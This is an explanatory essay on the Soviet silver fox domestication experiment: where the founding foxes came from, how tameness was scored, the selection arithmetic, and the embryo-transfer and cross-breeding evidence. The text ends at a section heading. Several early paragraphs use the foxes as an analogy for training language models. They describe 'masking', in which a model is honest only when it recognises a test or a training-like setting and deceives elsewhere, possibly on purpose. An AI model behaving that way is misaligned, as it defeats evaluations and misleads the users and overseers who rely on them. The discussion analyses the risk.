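# The Belyaev fox experiment: did selecting for tame behavior change the animals' temperament, and does training AI on behavior do the same?

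## The fox experiment and the question it raises

The Belyaev fox experiment, also known as the Russian Farm-Fox Experiment, is a breeding program that the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in 1959 at the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, Siberia. Belyaev and his colleague Lyudmila Trut worked with silver foxes, a dark-coated variety of the red fox (*Vulpes vulpes*). In each generation they bred from the foxes that reacted best to a human at the cage, selecting only for tameness. Forty years later most foxes in the line sought human contact, whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters' hands.

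Training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, somewhat resembles the fox experiment. Developers judge what the model writes and adjust it accordingly, as the breeders judged how a fox behaved and decided whether to breed it. Neither the breeders nor the developers directly choose the inner cause of the behavior. It is hard to determine whether that cause changes anyway in models, but there are six decades of evidence on the foxes.

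### Belyaev's hypothesis and the program he built

Belyaev knew fur farming well, and his question about domestication came out of it. In Science First Hand's *Selection of the Best Friend*, Trut recalled that Belyaev wondered why a hungry stray dog has two litters a year while a farm fox, with carefully planned housing and feed, has one. Many domestic mammals have lost the fixed breeding season of their wild relatives. Species as different as pigs, dogs and goats also often have white patches, curled tails or drooping ears, which are rare in their wild relatives. Belyaev's question was why these animals had changed in such similar ways when different peoples domesticated them in different places and centuries.

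Belyaev supposed that the answer was tameness, because life among humans had favored tolerance of humans before any other trait (Trut, *Early Canid Domestication*, 1999). An animal's reaction to people depends on its hormones and brain chemistry, and the genes that regulate these also help steer development from the embryo onward. Selection for tameness would therefore change the body as well as behavior, and in similar ways across species, since mammals share many of these regulatory genes. Biologists agree that the foxes became tame but still dispute how far they confirm the prediction about physical changes.

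To test the idea, Belyaev needed a species closely related to the dog that nobody had domesticated. Working on genetics could end a career in the Soviet Union, because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who had great political power, rejected Mendelian inheritance. Belyaev lost his post at a Moscow fur-breeding laboratory in 1948 because of his commitment to Mendelian genetics, but he continued his genetic research through the 1950s by calling it animal physiology. In 1958 he recruited Trut, who had just graduated from Moscow State University. Until 1967 she spent most of her time at Lesnoy, a large fur farm in the Altai region that housed the first foxes before the institute had its own farm. Belyaev died in 1985. According to Trut's obituary in Scientific American, *The Daring Russian Geneticist Whose Experiments on Silver Foxes Explained Domestication*, she devised the specific experiments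 and led the daily work until her death on October 9, 2024.

The program began with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Belyaev had already started work on an Estonian farm in the early 1950s, picking out foxes that tolerated people. The University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project* describes the 130 founders as farm foxes that showed the least avoidance of humans. Trut's team did not train the foxes. Most lived in cages and met people only in brief, timed sessions, so that handling would not explain friendliness in later generations.

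In 1970 the institute began breeding its most hostile foxes as a separate line. Commercial farms usually remove animals that react too aggressively to people (Johnson, Wittgenstein and colleagues, 2015, *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*), and the institute wanted to preserve that behavior for research. The breeders chose foxes for this line by how close a person could come before the caged fox turned hostile and how intensely it responded. The institute also keeps unselected foxes, which are farm animals bred for neither friendliness nor aggression. These are the usual comparison group, but an imperfect one, because farm life favors calmer animals even when no one intends it. Kukekova, Temnykh and colleagues (2011), in *Genetics of behavior in the silver fox*, point to free-living foxes with the coat colors of farm strains, probably descendants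 of escapees, which avoid humans less than ordinary red foxes do. Comparing tame foxes with unselected ones may therefore understate how far the tame line has moved from wild foxes.

The herd nearly disappeared in the 1990s. Trut's team cut it from 700 foxes in 1996 to 100 two years later because they could not pay for feed or salaries. On some days the staff stood by the road near the farm and asked passing drivers for donations. The cut also matters genetically, because chance changes the frequency of gene variants fastest in small populations. The program survived, and in 2015 Johnson and colleagues reported about 300 breeding animals in the tame line and about 150 in the aggressive line. By early 2017 the selection had run for 58 generations, according to Trut in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*.

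Around the experiment's sixtieth anniversary, Science First Hand reported that all the foxes now belonged to the "elite," the top class by the team's original criteria, so the original test could no longer sort them. Further progress would require new criteria and foxes that lived with people, but the farm could hardly find anyone willing to share a house with a fox for months, as Trut had done in the 1970s.

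### Foxes from Prince Edward Island

Belyaev's founding foxes came from fur farms, but the headline of Trut's 2017 article repeats the common mistake that they were wild. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) examines where the animals came from and how the mistake arose. Belyaev correctly described the founders as fur-farm foxes, but he also called the unselected population "wild controls," which contributed to the misconception.

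The foxes' ancestors had lived in captivity on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, since the late nineteenth century. Fur traders wanted a supply that did not depend on trapping, but most captive foxes would not breed, and vixens often ate their young. Two partners, Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton, succeeded after giving the animals large enclosures with hollow logs for dens. According to Lord and colleagues, they had a breeding pair by 1883 and started their farm in 1887; other histories put the beginning in 1895 or 1896. By 1913 a breeding pair sold for 30,000 Canadian dollars.

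Dalton bred for jet-black fur and Oulton for white barring on the outer hairs. Lord and colleagues found no report that anyone on the island deliberately bred for friendliness. But experts of the time linked docility to fertility, and a fox too frightened to raise a litter left no descendants, whatever trait its owner was breeding for. In the University of Illinois' *Genetic patterns of world’s farmed, domesticated foxes revealed via historical deep-dive*, the geneticist Halie Rando likewise says that while the farmers worked out how to reduce stress in the pens, they were also selecting the animals that suited farm life.

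In 1928 Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur trade, supplied 65 pairs of foxes from the island's Rosebank farm to establish fox farming in the Soviet Union. Evidence from mitochondrial DNA, a small ring of DNA outside the cell nucleus that offspring inherit from their mothers, is consistent with this historical record. In *On the origin of a domesticated species*, Statham, Trut and colleagues (2011) looked for the parent population of the Novosibirsk foxes. Their data record covers 24 animals, eight each from the tame, aggressive and unselected populations. Every mitochondrial lineage in the sample traced back to Canadian foxes, mostly from the east.

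Twenty-four foxes is a small sample, but a later, larger study supports the same conclusion. Rando, Alexander and colleagues (2024) found 15 mitochondrial lineages, all native to North America, among 369 foxes from ten farm populations in North America and Eurasia. Most lineages were consistent with an eastern Canadian origin, and a few came from Alaska or elsewhere in western North America. The Novosibirsk foxes did not differ in origin from other farm foxes. These studies rule out the story that Belyaev's team caught its founders in the Siberian forest, although the ancestors could still include an occasional wild Russian male, because mitochondrial DNA is inherited only from the mother.

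Accounts differ on how tame farm foxes were by 1959. Lord and colleagues call the Canadian stock unusually friendly and reproduce a 1922 photograph of Frank holding a fox in his arms. Kukekova and colleagues stress that most farm foxes still met humans with fear and aggression despite generations in captivity. Both descriptions can be right, because foxes in the same population can differ in temperament. *Human Social Evolution*, a paper on the theory that humans domesticated themselves, describes most of the original foxes as aggressive, fearful or both, with a few that were less hostile and explored the experimenter's gloved hand, and Belyaev bred from those few.

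Selection could therefore act on standing variation, the genetic differences that farm foxes already carried, without waiting for new mutations. Johnson and colleagues infer this from the speed of the change in the first ten generations, and Lord and colleagues agree. Starting with wild animals would have been much harder. When Trut's group tried to domesticate river otters caught in the wild, only eight of 50 contributed to the next generation. Belyaev started with foxes that farmers had already made easier to keep, so his experiment shows what strong selection does to such animals and is weaker evidence about the first steps in domesticating wild ones.

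### What a breeder can select

Breeders choose animals by phenotype, which is everything one can observe or measure about an animal, from its coat color to how it reacts when a hand enters the cage. The genotype, the set of gene variants an animal inherits from its parents, only partly determines the phenotype. A fox may be calm because of its genes or because someone reared it by hand, and its pups inherit only the genes. Taming changes a single animal, which comes to accept humans through experience such as hand-rearing. For the Novosibirsk foxes, tameness means an inherited readiness to tolerate or seek contact with humans.

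In artificial selection a person decides which animals reproduce. The choice changes the next generation only so far as differences in phenotype reflect differences in genes, and heritability measures how far they do. It is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that is due to additive genetic differences, meaning gene effects that sum and that parents pass on predictably. Animal breeders use a short formula:

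R = h² × S

Here S is the gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of their whole generation, h² is the heritability, and R is the expected gain in the offspring. In the early 1960s Trut's team crossed foxes of different behavior, swapped newborns between mothers and transplanted embryos, and estimated that genes account for about 35 percent of the variation in how farm foxes defended themselves against an experimenter. If that figure is a heritability in the strict sense, and the chosen parents score 10 points above their generation's average on a tameness scale, their pups should score about 3.5 points above that average. The 35 percent describes differences among foxes in one population, not the share of any single fox's fear that comes from genes.

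Temperament is a lasting disposition to react with fear, aggression or friendliness, and it causes behavior across many situations. Nobody can score it directly. S and R in the formula are both differences in test scores, so the calculation is the same whatever inside the fox produces those scores.

Language models acquire their behavior differently. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. In the first stage of training, a program runs the model on enormous amounts of text, compares its predictions with the words that actually follow, and calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have made the right word more probable. It then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that helps and repeats the procedure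 many times. This method is called gradient descent. The resulting model can continue almost any text, courteous or vicious. In a later stage, called behavioral training, the model writes its own answers, and people, another model or an automatic check (such as a test of whether computer code runs correctly) judge them. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters based on these judgments, so that answers like the approved ones become more likely.

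### Changed disposition or masking

Selection in Novosibirsk acted on what a fox did during a short test, so any heritable cause of a good score could have spread. Two foxes might both stand quietly while a gloved hand reaches into the cage, one because it has little fear of people and the other because it is as frightened as any farm fox but freezes instead of biting. They would get the same score on a scale that counted only flight and bites. Both would breed, and if freezing were heritable, it would become more common and more reliable in later generations.

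The fearless fox has a changed disposition, while the frozen one is masking, meaning that it behaves well where people test it but is still disposed to behave badly. Their behavior would differ once circumstances changed. A fox with less fear should stay calm with a stranger, in an open enclosure or in somebody's house, and handling should cause it less physical stress. A masking fox might bite as soon as whatever made it freeze was missing, and its stress hormones should run about as high as those of an unselected fox. The question is only whether the disposition toward humans changed. Selection did not have to abolish aggression in general, and it plainly didn't, since Trut watched tame pups snarl fiercely at one another as they competed for a handler's attention.

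For a language model, "disposition" means a stable tendency in what it writes and does across situations. The term does not imply that the model feels anything. Suppose developers train a model not to deceive its users. If training changes the disposition, the model will also be honest in conversations no one reviews and in kinds of work the training didn't include. If training produces masking, the model will be honest when the input resembles training or a test but will still tend to deceive in other situations. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, would make masking easier because the model could behave well only when it detected signs of a test.

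Masking in this sense does not require a plan. The frozen fox is not trying to fool anyone, and a model could learn the same pattern because the updates reinforced only its good behavior while it was being judged. A model that can reason about its own training might also mask on purpose, which the breeders in Novosibirsk never had to consider with their foxes.

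## Tameness: how it was scored and how fast it rose

In practice, tameness in Novosibirsk meant a score on a standard test, and the breeders could change temperament only by using that score to choose which foxes to breed.

In the early years, Trut put on gloves two inches thick, stood beside each fox's closed cage, then opened the door and placed a stick inside. She tested hundreds of foxes this way every year and gave the calmest the highest scores. Foxes that were aggressive or cowered at the back of the cage scored low. The few that watched her without reacting either way became the parents of the next generation. These foxes tolerated people but did not seem to enjoy their company.

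### From the first month to the final score

By 1999 a series of tests had replaced the single encounter at the cage. According to Trut, the team first tested a pup at one month, while it still lived with its mother. An experimenter held out food and tried to stroke and handle the pup. Each pup went through this twice, once in a cage and once loose in an enclosure with other pups, where it could approach either the person or another pup. The team repeated the test every month until the pups were six or seven months old. The pups left their mothers by two months and moved into their own cages at three.

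Each fox got its final score at seven or eight months, when it reached sexual maturity and the breeders had to decide whether to keep it. Trut describes the result as a class, while Kukekova and colleagues number the same descriptions from 0 (neither aggressive nor friendly) to 4.

| Class | Score | Behavior toward the experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| III | 0.5–1.0 | Keeps away, or bites when someone strokes or handles it; comes for food |
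| II | 1.5–2.0 | Accepts petting and handling but shows no friendliness |
| I | 2.5–3.0 | Wags its tail and whines |
| IE, the "domesticated elite" | 3.5–4.0 | Seeks contact, whimpers for attention, sniffs and licks people |

The team added the elite class in the sixth generation, when some pups were too tame for the existing classes. Pups in the fourth and fifth generations had already wagged their tails when Trut approached, at an age when they could barely walk. Elite pups showed the full set of behaviors before they were a month old.

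Because a pup may approach a hand only for the food, the scale puts foxes that take food but avoid or bite the hand that touches them in the lowest class, Class III. By 1999, even these foxes were tamer than the calmest ordinary farm foxes, which would not let a person feed them by hand. The classes therefore rank foxes within the tame line, and a Class III fox is not necessarily as wild as the founders were.

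The scores are also only a ranking of behaviors. The step from biting to tolerance may not be as large as the step from tail-wagging to licking, so any calculation of how fast tameness rose is less exact than it looks.

### The aggressive line and the video method

The breeders soon needed a different scale for the foxes they were selecting for hostility, because a scale with fine steps between tolerating and licking a person could not rank foxes that all wanted to bite. Behavior in the original farm population had varied continuously from one extreme to the other, but after a short period of selection the tame and hostile lines no longer overlapped.

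Scores for the aggressive line run from −1.5 to −4 and depend mostly on how little provocation a fox needs to become aggressive. At −1.5 the fox stays calm when the cage opens but bares its teeth and snarls if someone tries to touch it. At −2 it growls and tries to bite when the experimenter moves a protected arm toward it. At −2.5 it growls as soon as a person stands at the open cage, and at −3 it attacks. At −3.5 it attacks while the cage is still closed, and at −4 it starts snarling as soon as it sees a human. The scale originally started at 0, but after many generations no fox in the line scored between 0 and −1.5.

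Two scales were enough for choosing parents within each line, but they worked badly for the offspring of crosses between the lines, which geneticists needed to look for the genes involved. A crossbred fox might combine parts of both patterns, and neither scale covered such a mix. Researchers therefore filmed the foxes and broke their behavior into small observations. The filmed test, adapted from the breeders' existing test, had four steps in a fixed order. In the third step, the observer tried to touch the fox.

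The researchers used the films to draw up more than 300 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the fox wagged its tail, pinned its ears or stayed at the front wall of the cage. In *Measurement of Segregating Behaviors in Experimental Silver Fox Pedigrees* (2008), Kukekova, Trut and colleagues reduced an initial list of 311 traits to 50 that distinguished the populations and did not duplicate one another. A later set of 98 traits includes those 50 and others that capture more than the difference between tame and aggressive foxes.

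The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the answers on which the animals differ most. It next finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The procedure uses no information about which foxes are tame. With the 50 traits, the first sum accounted for more than 44 percent of the variation and clearly separated tame foxes from aggressive and wild-type ones. With the 98 traits and 1,003 foxes, most of them crossbred, it accounted for 33 percent. Foxes with more tame ancestors scored closer to the tame end on average. The scores therefore reflect something inherited, although the breeders had never used them to select foxes.

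The next component accounted for 9 percent of the variation. Kukekova and colleagues tentatively interpret it as a difference between bold and shy animals, found in both tame and aggressive foxes. Shyness makes an aggressive fox look less aggressive than it is, and a tame fox less tame. Boldness and tameness scores were strongly correlated, at 0.75 to 0.8, in foxes with one tame and one crossbred parent, but the correlation was close to zero among the offspring of two crossbred parents, whose behavior covered the whole range. In the tame line, once nearly all the foxes were friendly, the boldest would have shown their friendliness most clearly, so the breeders may have selected for boldness as well.

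### A frozen fox and a hand-reared fox

How well the test measured tameness depends on whether foxes that weren't tame could also pass it. On the 1999 scale, a frightened fox that froze instead of biting could reach Class II if it let the experimenter handle it, but no higher, because the two upper classes required friendly behavior. In the enclosure, a frightened pup would also have to walk up to the person when it could join other pups instead.

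The risk was greater in the first generations, when the best available foxes were those that did nothing. Trut marked down foxes that cowered, even if they didn't bite. But she had to judge by eye whether a motionless fox was calm or stiff with fear, and some frightened foxes may well have become parents. Their advantage would not have lasted, because once elite foxes are common enough, breeders who keep only a few males can choose them all from the elite, and a fox that merely tolerates handling then leaves no offspring.

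In *Selective breeding and selection mapping using a novel wild-derived heterogeneous stock*, researchers bred mice for tameness and tested over 400 in each generation. The experimenter put each mouse in an open box and held a gloved hand about 10 centimeters away, moving the fingers slightly. The hand followed the mouse if it retreated and stayed in place if it approached. The score was the time the mouse spent heading toward the hand or touching it, so a mouse that froze in a corner would have scored almost nothing.

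A hand-reared fox presents the opposite problem. If someone bottle-fed a pup from an ordinary farm line and played with it every day, at eight months it might wag its tail and lick the experimenter. An observer who didn't know its history would have to score it as tame, even though its tameness came from experience and its pups would not inherit it. More detailed scoring could not reveal this, because the fox really would be behaving tamely.

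The Novosibirsk team dealt with the problem outside the test, by limiting the foxes' contact with people. Pups still spent their first weeks with mothers of very different temperaments and might have learned from them, so Trut's team also moved newborns and embryos between mothers. A score is therefore evidence of tameness only if the fox grew up under the standard conditions.

### How few foxes became parents

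The speed of selection depends on what share of the animals are allowed to breed. In 1999 Trut wrote that in recent years the team had typically let no more than 4 or 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females breed. *Human Social Evolution* puts the share at about 10 percent of each generation, and Scientific American's *Man's new best friend?* puts it at less than 20 percent. These figures are compatible, since 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of the females make 12.5 percent overall if equal numbers of each are born.

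Breeders can be stricter in choosing males because one male can father several litters in a season. The team selected for high scores but also avoided mating close relatives, so a very tame fox could be passed over if too many of its siblings had already been chosen.

The breeder's equation, R = h² × S, turns these percentages into an expected gain, R. S is the parents' average score minus their generation's average. If scores follow a bell curve and the breeders keep only the animals above a cutoff, S depends only on the fraction they keep and on the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. The best 5 percent average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the best 20 percent average 1.40. Plant and animal breeders call these numbers selection intensities.

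Pups get half their genes from each parent, so the two intensities count equally:

S = (2.06 + 1.40) / 2 = 1.73 standard deviations

R = 0.35 × 1.73 = 0.61 standard deviations per generation

Trut's team estimated the 0.35 figure in the early 1960s. Disagreement over the number of parents hardly affects the result. If the breeders kept the best 10 percent of both sexes, the intensity would be 1.76 and the gain again 0.61. If they kept 20 percent of both, the gain would still be 0.49.

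At 0.61 per generation, the average fox would be tamer than 97 or 98 percent of the starting population after just over three generations.

### How fast the elite class grew

In these accounts, the team reported what share of foxes reached the elite class, but not average scores. Trut gives 2 percent for the sixth generation, 18 percent for the tenth, 35 percent for the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent for 1999, after 30 to 35 generations of selection.

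These shares give a rough measure of the change. Suppose that tameness follows a bell curve with a constant spread and that foxes above a fixed cutoff count as elite. If 2 percent of foxes are above the cutoff, the average is 2.05 standard deviations below it. As the average rises, a larger share of foxes is above the cutoff.

| Generation | Elite share | Average relative to the elite cutoff, in standard deviations | Shift per generation since the previous row |
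|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 2.05 below | |
| 10 | 18% | 0.92 below | 0.28 |
| 20 | 35% | 0.39 below | 0.05 |
| 30–35 | 70–80% | 0.52–0.84 above | 0.06–0.12 |

Tameness rose less than half as fast as the breeder's equation predicts between generations 6 and 10, and less than a tenth as fast between generations 10 and 20. With a steady gain of 0.61 per generation, about 64 percent of foxes would have been elite by the tenth generation, and nearly all by the thirteenth.

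The share of elite foxes seems to have stopped rising after 1999. Trut still put it at about 70 percent in 2017, though Science First Hand reported around 2019 that every fox was elite. The two figures almost certainly cover different animals or use different standards. The generation count is also imprecise. The 2017 article gives 58 generations, but foxes breed once a year, so a herd that had reached 30 to 35 generations by 1999 could have reached at most about 53 by early 2017. The figure of 58 probably counts breeding seasons since 1959.

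### Why the prediction was too high

Part of the gap may come from applying figures from the 1990s to the 1960s. A herd that starts with 130 animals and has to grow cannot discard 80 percent of its young females. If the team at first bred from the best 20 percent of males and half the females, the expected gain drops to about 0.39 per generation. Passing over good foxes to avoid inbreeding would lower it further, so the early rise of 0.28 would not be surprising.

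The heritability is also uncertain. Trut's estimate of 35 percent may include effects of particular gene combinations, which parents do not pass on intact and which the breeder's equation leaves out. The estimate is also for defensive behavior, whereas elite foxes stand out for active friendliness. According to Johnson and colleagues, the breeders first removed fearful and aggressive animals and only then selected for friendliness. Kukekova and colleagues caution that fearfulness, aggressiveness and shyness need not share a mechanism, and neither need sociability and confidence. A heritability of 16 percent for whatever separates elite foxes from the rest would reproduce the early rise at the full selection intensity.

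Neither correction is nearly large enough to explain why tameness barely rose between generations 10 and 20. Heritability would have had to fall to about 0.03 to produce so little change. Crosses with outside foxes might have had a large effect. Trut writes that the team kept inbreeding low partly by mating its animals with foxes from commercial farms, but Johnson and colleagues describe the tame population as a closed line. If Trut's account holds for those years, the crosses would have undone some of the progress. For instance, if a tenth of the parents came from a farm population whose average inherited tameness was three standard deviations lower, the next generation would lose 0.3 standard deviations, or half the predicted gain. Neither source reports how many farm foxes the team used.

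The test became less useful as the foxes grew tamer. When only 2 percent of foxes were elite, membership in that class was enough to identify the tamest, but once 70 percent were elite, a breeder who relied on the class alone had to choose almost at random among most of the herd. Even if every parent was elite, the greatest possible gain would then be about 0.17 standard deviations per generation, falling to 0.12 when 80 percent were elite. This limit fits the slow progress after the twentieth generation fairly well, but it cannot account for the decade before, when elite foxes were still a minority and the limit was at least 0.37.

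The foxes may also have become more alike. According to the University of Illinois, little behavioral variation remained by 1985. The share of elite foxes could still have risen from 35 percent in the twentieth generation to 70 or 80 percent later if most foxes were bunched just below the cutoff, because a small improvement would carry many of them across it. While the average was still below the cutoff, a shrinking spread would also have held down the share of elite foxes, so the table would understate how much the average fox had changed. Selection narrows the spread because the breeders choose parents that resemble one another.

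The published shares are not enough to determine how much each of these factors contributed, but they do limit claims about the experiment's speed. Although a new kind of behavior appeared within six generations, it took more than twenty for most of the foxes to show it.

### Where the new behavior came from

Selection may have produced the elite pups without new genes, even though none of the early foxes behaved like them. If the average had risen by 0.28 standard deviations in each of the first six generations, the elite cutoff would have been about 3.8 standard deviations above the founders' average. Only about one fox in 12,000 reaches that level by chance, so a group of 130 founders would be unlikely to include one, even if together they carried every gene variant needed to produce it.

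Standing variation can produce such animals because many genes each have a small effect. Suppose 100 genes each have a variant that makes a fox slightly tamer. A fox has two copies of every gene, so it can carry from 0 to 200 of these variants. If each variant makes up 30 percent of the copies in the herd, the average fox carries 60, and a fox with 100 is rarer than one in a hundred million. If selection then raises each variant to 50 percent, the average fox carries 100, and an animal that practically could not have existed in the founding herd becomes ordinary. Mating has brought together variants that were scattered among different foxes, without any new mutations. With a heritability of 0.35, this would take about six generations at the pace the breeder's equation predicts, and about thirteen at the pace of 0.28.

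A new mutation would take much longer to have an effect. A helpful one would first have to occur, and there is little opportunity for that in a few hundred foxes over six years. It would then start as a single copy, one of 260 in a herd of 130, and might disappear by chance before selection could favor it. Johnson and colleagues used this reasoning to draw their inference from the speed of the early change.

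The aggressive line supports the same inference. It also came from farm foxes, but was selected in the opposite direction until none of its animals would quietly let a person touch them. Farm foxes must therefore have carried variants favoring hostility as well as variants favoring friendliness. Selection also did not use up the foxes' overall genetic diversity. Johnson and colleagues compared 20 foxes from each line at tens of thousands of points in the DNA and found considerable diversity in both after more than 40 generations, with somewhat less in the tame line.

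The founding herd of 130 foxes was large enough to hold most of the genetic variants common on fur farms. If the founders had been a random sample, a variant that made up 1 percent of the copies of a gene among farm foxes would have had about a 93 percent chance of being in the herd. A variant ten times rarer would probably have been missing, and however strictly the breeders selected, they could then have obtained it only through a new mutation or a cross with outside foxes.

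## Inherited temperament told apart from learned restraint

A fox that stays calm when someone reaches into its cage may have learned that people are harmless. It may instead be holding back an urge to attack, or it may have no such urge. Researchers cannot tell these foxes apart from one test at the cage, but they can also look at the foxes' relatives and at how the foxes behave elsewhere.

Taming is the process by which an animal learns to accept people, and all captive animals go through some of it. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion on fur farming, therefore prefers a definition of domestication that excludes the effects of an animal's own experience. Restraint is harder to test for because it can be learned or inherited. A fox could learn that biting gains it nothing, or it could inherit a tendency to freeze. Evidence that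 foxes inherit their tameness therefore does not yet show that they have lost the urge to attack.

| Situation | If the fox learned to accept people | If it restrains an intact urge | If it lacks the urge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained pups | As wary as other farm pups | Quiet at best, with no reason to approach | Friendly from the first contacts |
| Pups with a mother from the other line | Behave like the foster mother | Behave like the foster mother if restraint is learned, like the genetic mother if it is inherited | Behave like the genetic mother |
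| Crosses between the lines | Ancestry makes no difference | Ancestry matters if restraint is inherited | Hostility falls as tame ancestry rises |
| Strangers, new places, sudden alarms | Calm only where conditions are familiar | Attacks when restraint fails | Calm in most conditions |

### How much the foxes could learn from people

Trut's team kept the foxes' contact with humans brief. On the 1999 schedule, an experimenter offered each pup food 12 to 14 times by the time it was six or seven months old, in addition to any contact it had with the keepers. Such contact can matter because early treatment has lasting effects on mammals' behavior. Malyavko and Meister (2021) start from this established finding in *The Effect of Early Treatment on the Behavior of Foxes toward Humans*, a Russian conference abstract, and cite V. Pedersen's work on handling farm-fox pups after weaning.

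The tests cannot have taught the elite pups to be friendly, because they were already whimpering for attention before the first test at one month. Trut found that ordinary fox pups open their eyes at 18 or 19 days and tame pups about a day earlier, so by the first test an elite pup had been able to see people for less than two weeks.

The aggressive line had the same opportunities to learn. *Foxes under Domestication* (Trut, Herbek and colleagues, 2013, in Russian) describes the 1,003 foxes that researchers filmed for the genetic studies. All lived in the same conditions, had the same contact with humans and took the test in the same periods. If that much contact were enough to make a fox accept people, the 80 aggressive foxes in the sample should have accepted them too.

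Experience still played a part in the early generations. Fourth-generation pups first wagged their tails in response to stroking and other friendly touch early in life, according to *The Fox Domestication Experiment and the Evolution of Dogs*, a review in Russian by Trut, Kharlamova and colleagues (2021). The breeders favored pups that wagged their tails, and pups in later generations wagged them without being stroked. The biologist Conrad Waddington called this kind of change genetic assimilation. Selection lowers the threshold for a trait that at first needs a trigger from the environment, until the trait appears without one.

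Tame pups also have more time to get used to people. Unselected pups start to fear unfamiliar things at six weeks, and tame pups start at nine weeks or later. Kukekova and colleagues similarly put the socialization period, in which a young animal forms its first social bonds, at 60 days for tame pups and less than 45 days for unselected pups. At the second monthly test, when the pups were about 60 days old, an unselected pup would have been fearful for more than two weeks, while a tame pup would not yet have reached that stage. The same few minutes with a person could therefore have made the unselected pup more afraid of people and the tame pup more comfortable with them.

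So part of what the tame line inherited may be a readiness to learn that people are harmless. That is still an inherited difference in temperament, but a tame fox's friendliness could then depend on meeting people early. Raising tame pups out of sight of humans until the first test would show how much their friendliness depends on that early contact.

### Exchanging newborns and embryos

To find out whether pups learned their behavior from their mothers, Trut's team swapped newborn pups between tame mothers and mothers from outside the tame line. Fostered pups couldn't learn from their birth mothers, but a frightened mother's hormones might have affected their development during the seven weeks in her womb, so the team also transplanted embryos between mothers.

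Each operation involved a tame and an aggressive vixen, both about a week pregnant. A fox's uterus has two branches, called horns, and each held embryos. Trut anesthetized both vixens, opened the donor's abdomen, removed the embryos from one horn and put them in a nutrient liquid. She then removed the embryos from one horn of the second vixen and replaced them with the donor's. The donor was tame in some pairs and aggressive in others. According to Nautilus' *How We Really Tamed the Dog*, an excerpt from the book Trut wrote with the biologist Lee Dugatkin, the embryos were about eight days old and spent no more than five or six minutes outside the body.

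The recipient kept her own embryos in the other horn, so she gave birth to a mixed litter. To tell the pups apart, Trut had chosen parents that would give the two sets different coat colors. She and her colleague Tamara Kuzhutova began recording the pups' behavior as soon as they left the nest and met people.

In one litter, an aggressive vixen raised both her own pups and pups from a tame mother. The transplanted pups could barely walk, but they rushed to the cage door and wagged their tails when a person stood there. The vixen growled at them, seized them by the neck and threw them back into the nest. Her own pups growled at people and ran to the nest by themselves. Trut reports that pups in other litters also behaved like their genetic mothers.

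The design is strong because all the pups in a mixed litter shared a womb from the second week of pregnancy, and later the same milk, nest and keepers. The transplanted pups grew friendly even while their foster mother was punishing them for it. Surgery is unlikely to explain the difference, because it would have had to make embryos from one line tame and those from the other aggressive. The results are strong evidence that pups did not learn either acceptance or restraint from their mothers. They do not rule out inherited restraint, which a transplanted embryo would carry with it.

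The published evidence from the embryo transfers is much weaker than the experiment's design. Trut's article and the longer account in Nautilus describe the transfers but don't give the number of operations, surviving litters or pups. Kukekova and colleagues call the demonstration careful and cite Trut's publications from 1980, the year of her doctoral dissertation, but they don't give these counts either.

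A few litters could have been enough to show that descent mattered. Suppose a litter of six includes two transplanted pups from a tame mother, and exactly two of the six behave tamely. If descent made no difference, the two tame pups would be the transplanted ones in only one such litter out of 15, and the chance of this happening in two litters in a row would be one in 225. But this calculation assumes unbiased observers. The researchers identified the pups by coat color, so they could tell which ones to expect to be friendly, and neither account mentions an observer who did not know the color code.

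The accounts also disagree about when this happened. Trut's 1999 article dates the crosses, fostering and embryo transfers to the early 1960s. The University of Illinois puts them in the 1970s, and Kukekova and colleagues put the fostering and transfers in the late 1970s. Nautilus reports that Trut learned the operation around 1974, when nobody had yet transplanted fox embryos. Exchanges with the aggressive line must have happened at the later dates, because that line did not exist before 1970. Trut's estimate that genes explain 35 percent of the variation in defensive behavior may therefore rest mostly on the earlier crosses. Two lines selected in opposite directions can differ almost entirely for genetic reasons, even if genes explain only a third of the variation in the population they came from.

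### Crosses and the possibility that fear hides aggression

Crosses between the lines support the same conclusion as the transplants. In the filmed sample, most of the 93 first-generation crosses scored between the two parent lines, though the scores overlapped with those of both. All the foxes had the same contact with people, so experience cannot explain why foxes with a larger share of tame ancestors were tamer.

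Some crossbred foxes show a mix of friendly and hostile behavior, which suggests that a fox can inherit friendliness without losing hostility. The same mix might also appear if tame foxes still had a hostile urge but inherited a restraint on it, because crossing could separate the two. The crosses therefore do little to show whether tame foxes restrain a hostile urge or lack one.

When the experiment began, about 30 percent of farm foxes reacted to people with marked aggression, 20 percent with fear, and 40 percent with a mixture of the two, according to Trut, Kharlamova and colleagues. The founders of the tame line came from the remaining 10 percent. Among more than 500 adult foxes at Lesnoy, the more aggressive animals tended to be less fearful, with a correlation of −0.44 in the team's unpublished data. The Soviet biologist Krushinsky had seen a similar relation in dogs and concluded that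 the stronger reaction suppresses the weaker one.

If Krushinsky was right, a frightened fox might not bite only because its fear suppresses its aggression. A breeder who removed only the foxes that bit could produce a line of terrified animals that were still disposed to attack. His conclusion is open to dispute. Trut, Kharlamova and colleagues cite a study of more than 76,000 dogs in which more fearful dogs tended to be more aggressive, a result they find hard to interpret.

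Belyaev's team selected against fear as well as aggression. If fear had been holding aggression back, attacks should have become more common as the foxes grew less afraid. But Trut, Herbek and colleagues report that both reactions disappeared within three or four generations. "Disappeared" is probably too strong, since the 1999 scale still had a class for foxes that fled or bit when handled. Still, nothing in these accounts suggests that hostility returned as fear declined, so fear was probably not what kept the tame foxes from attacking. An inherited inhibition unrelated to fear would also fit the record, but it would not explain why the foxes came forward to lick people's hands.

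### Pushinka's months in a house

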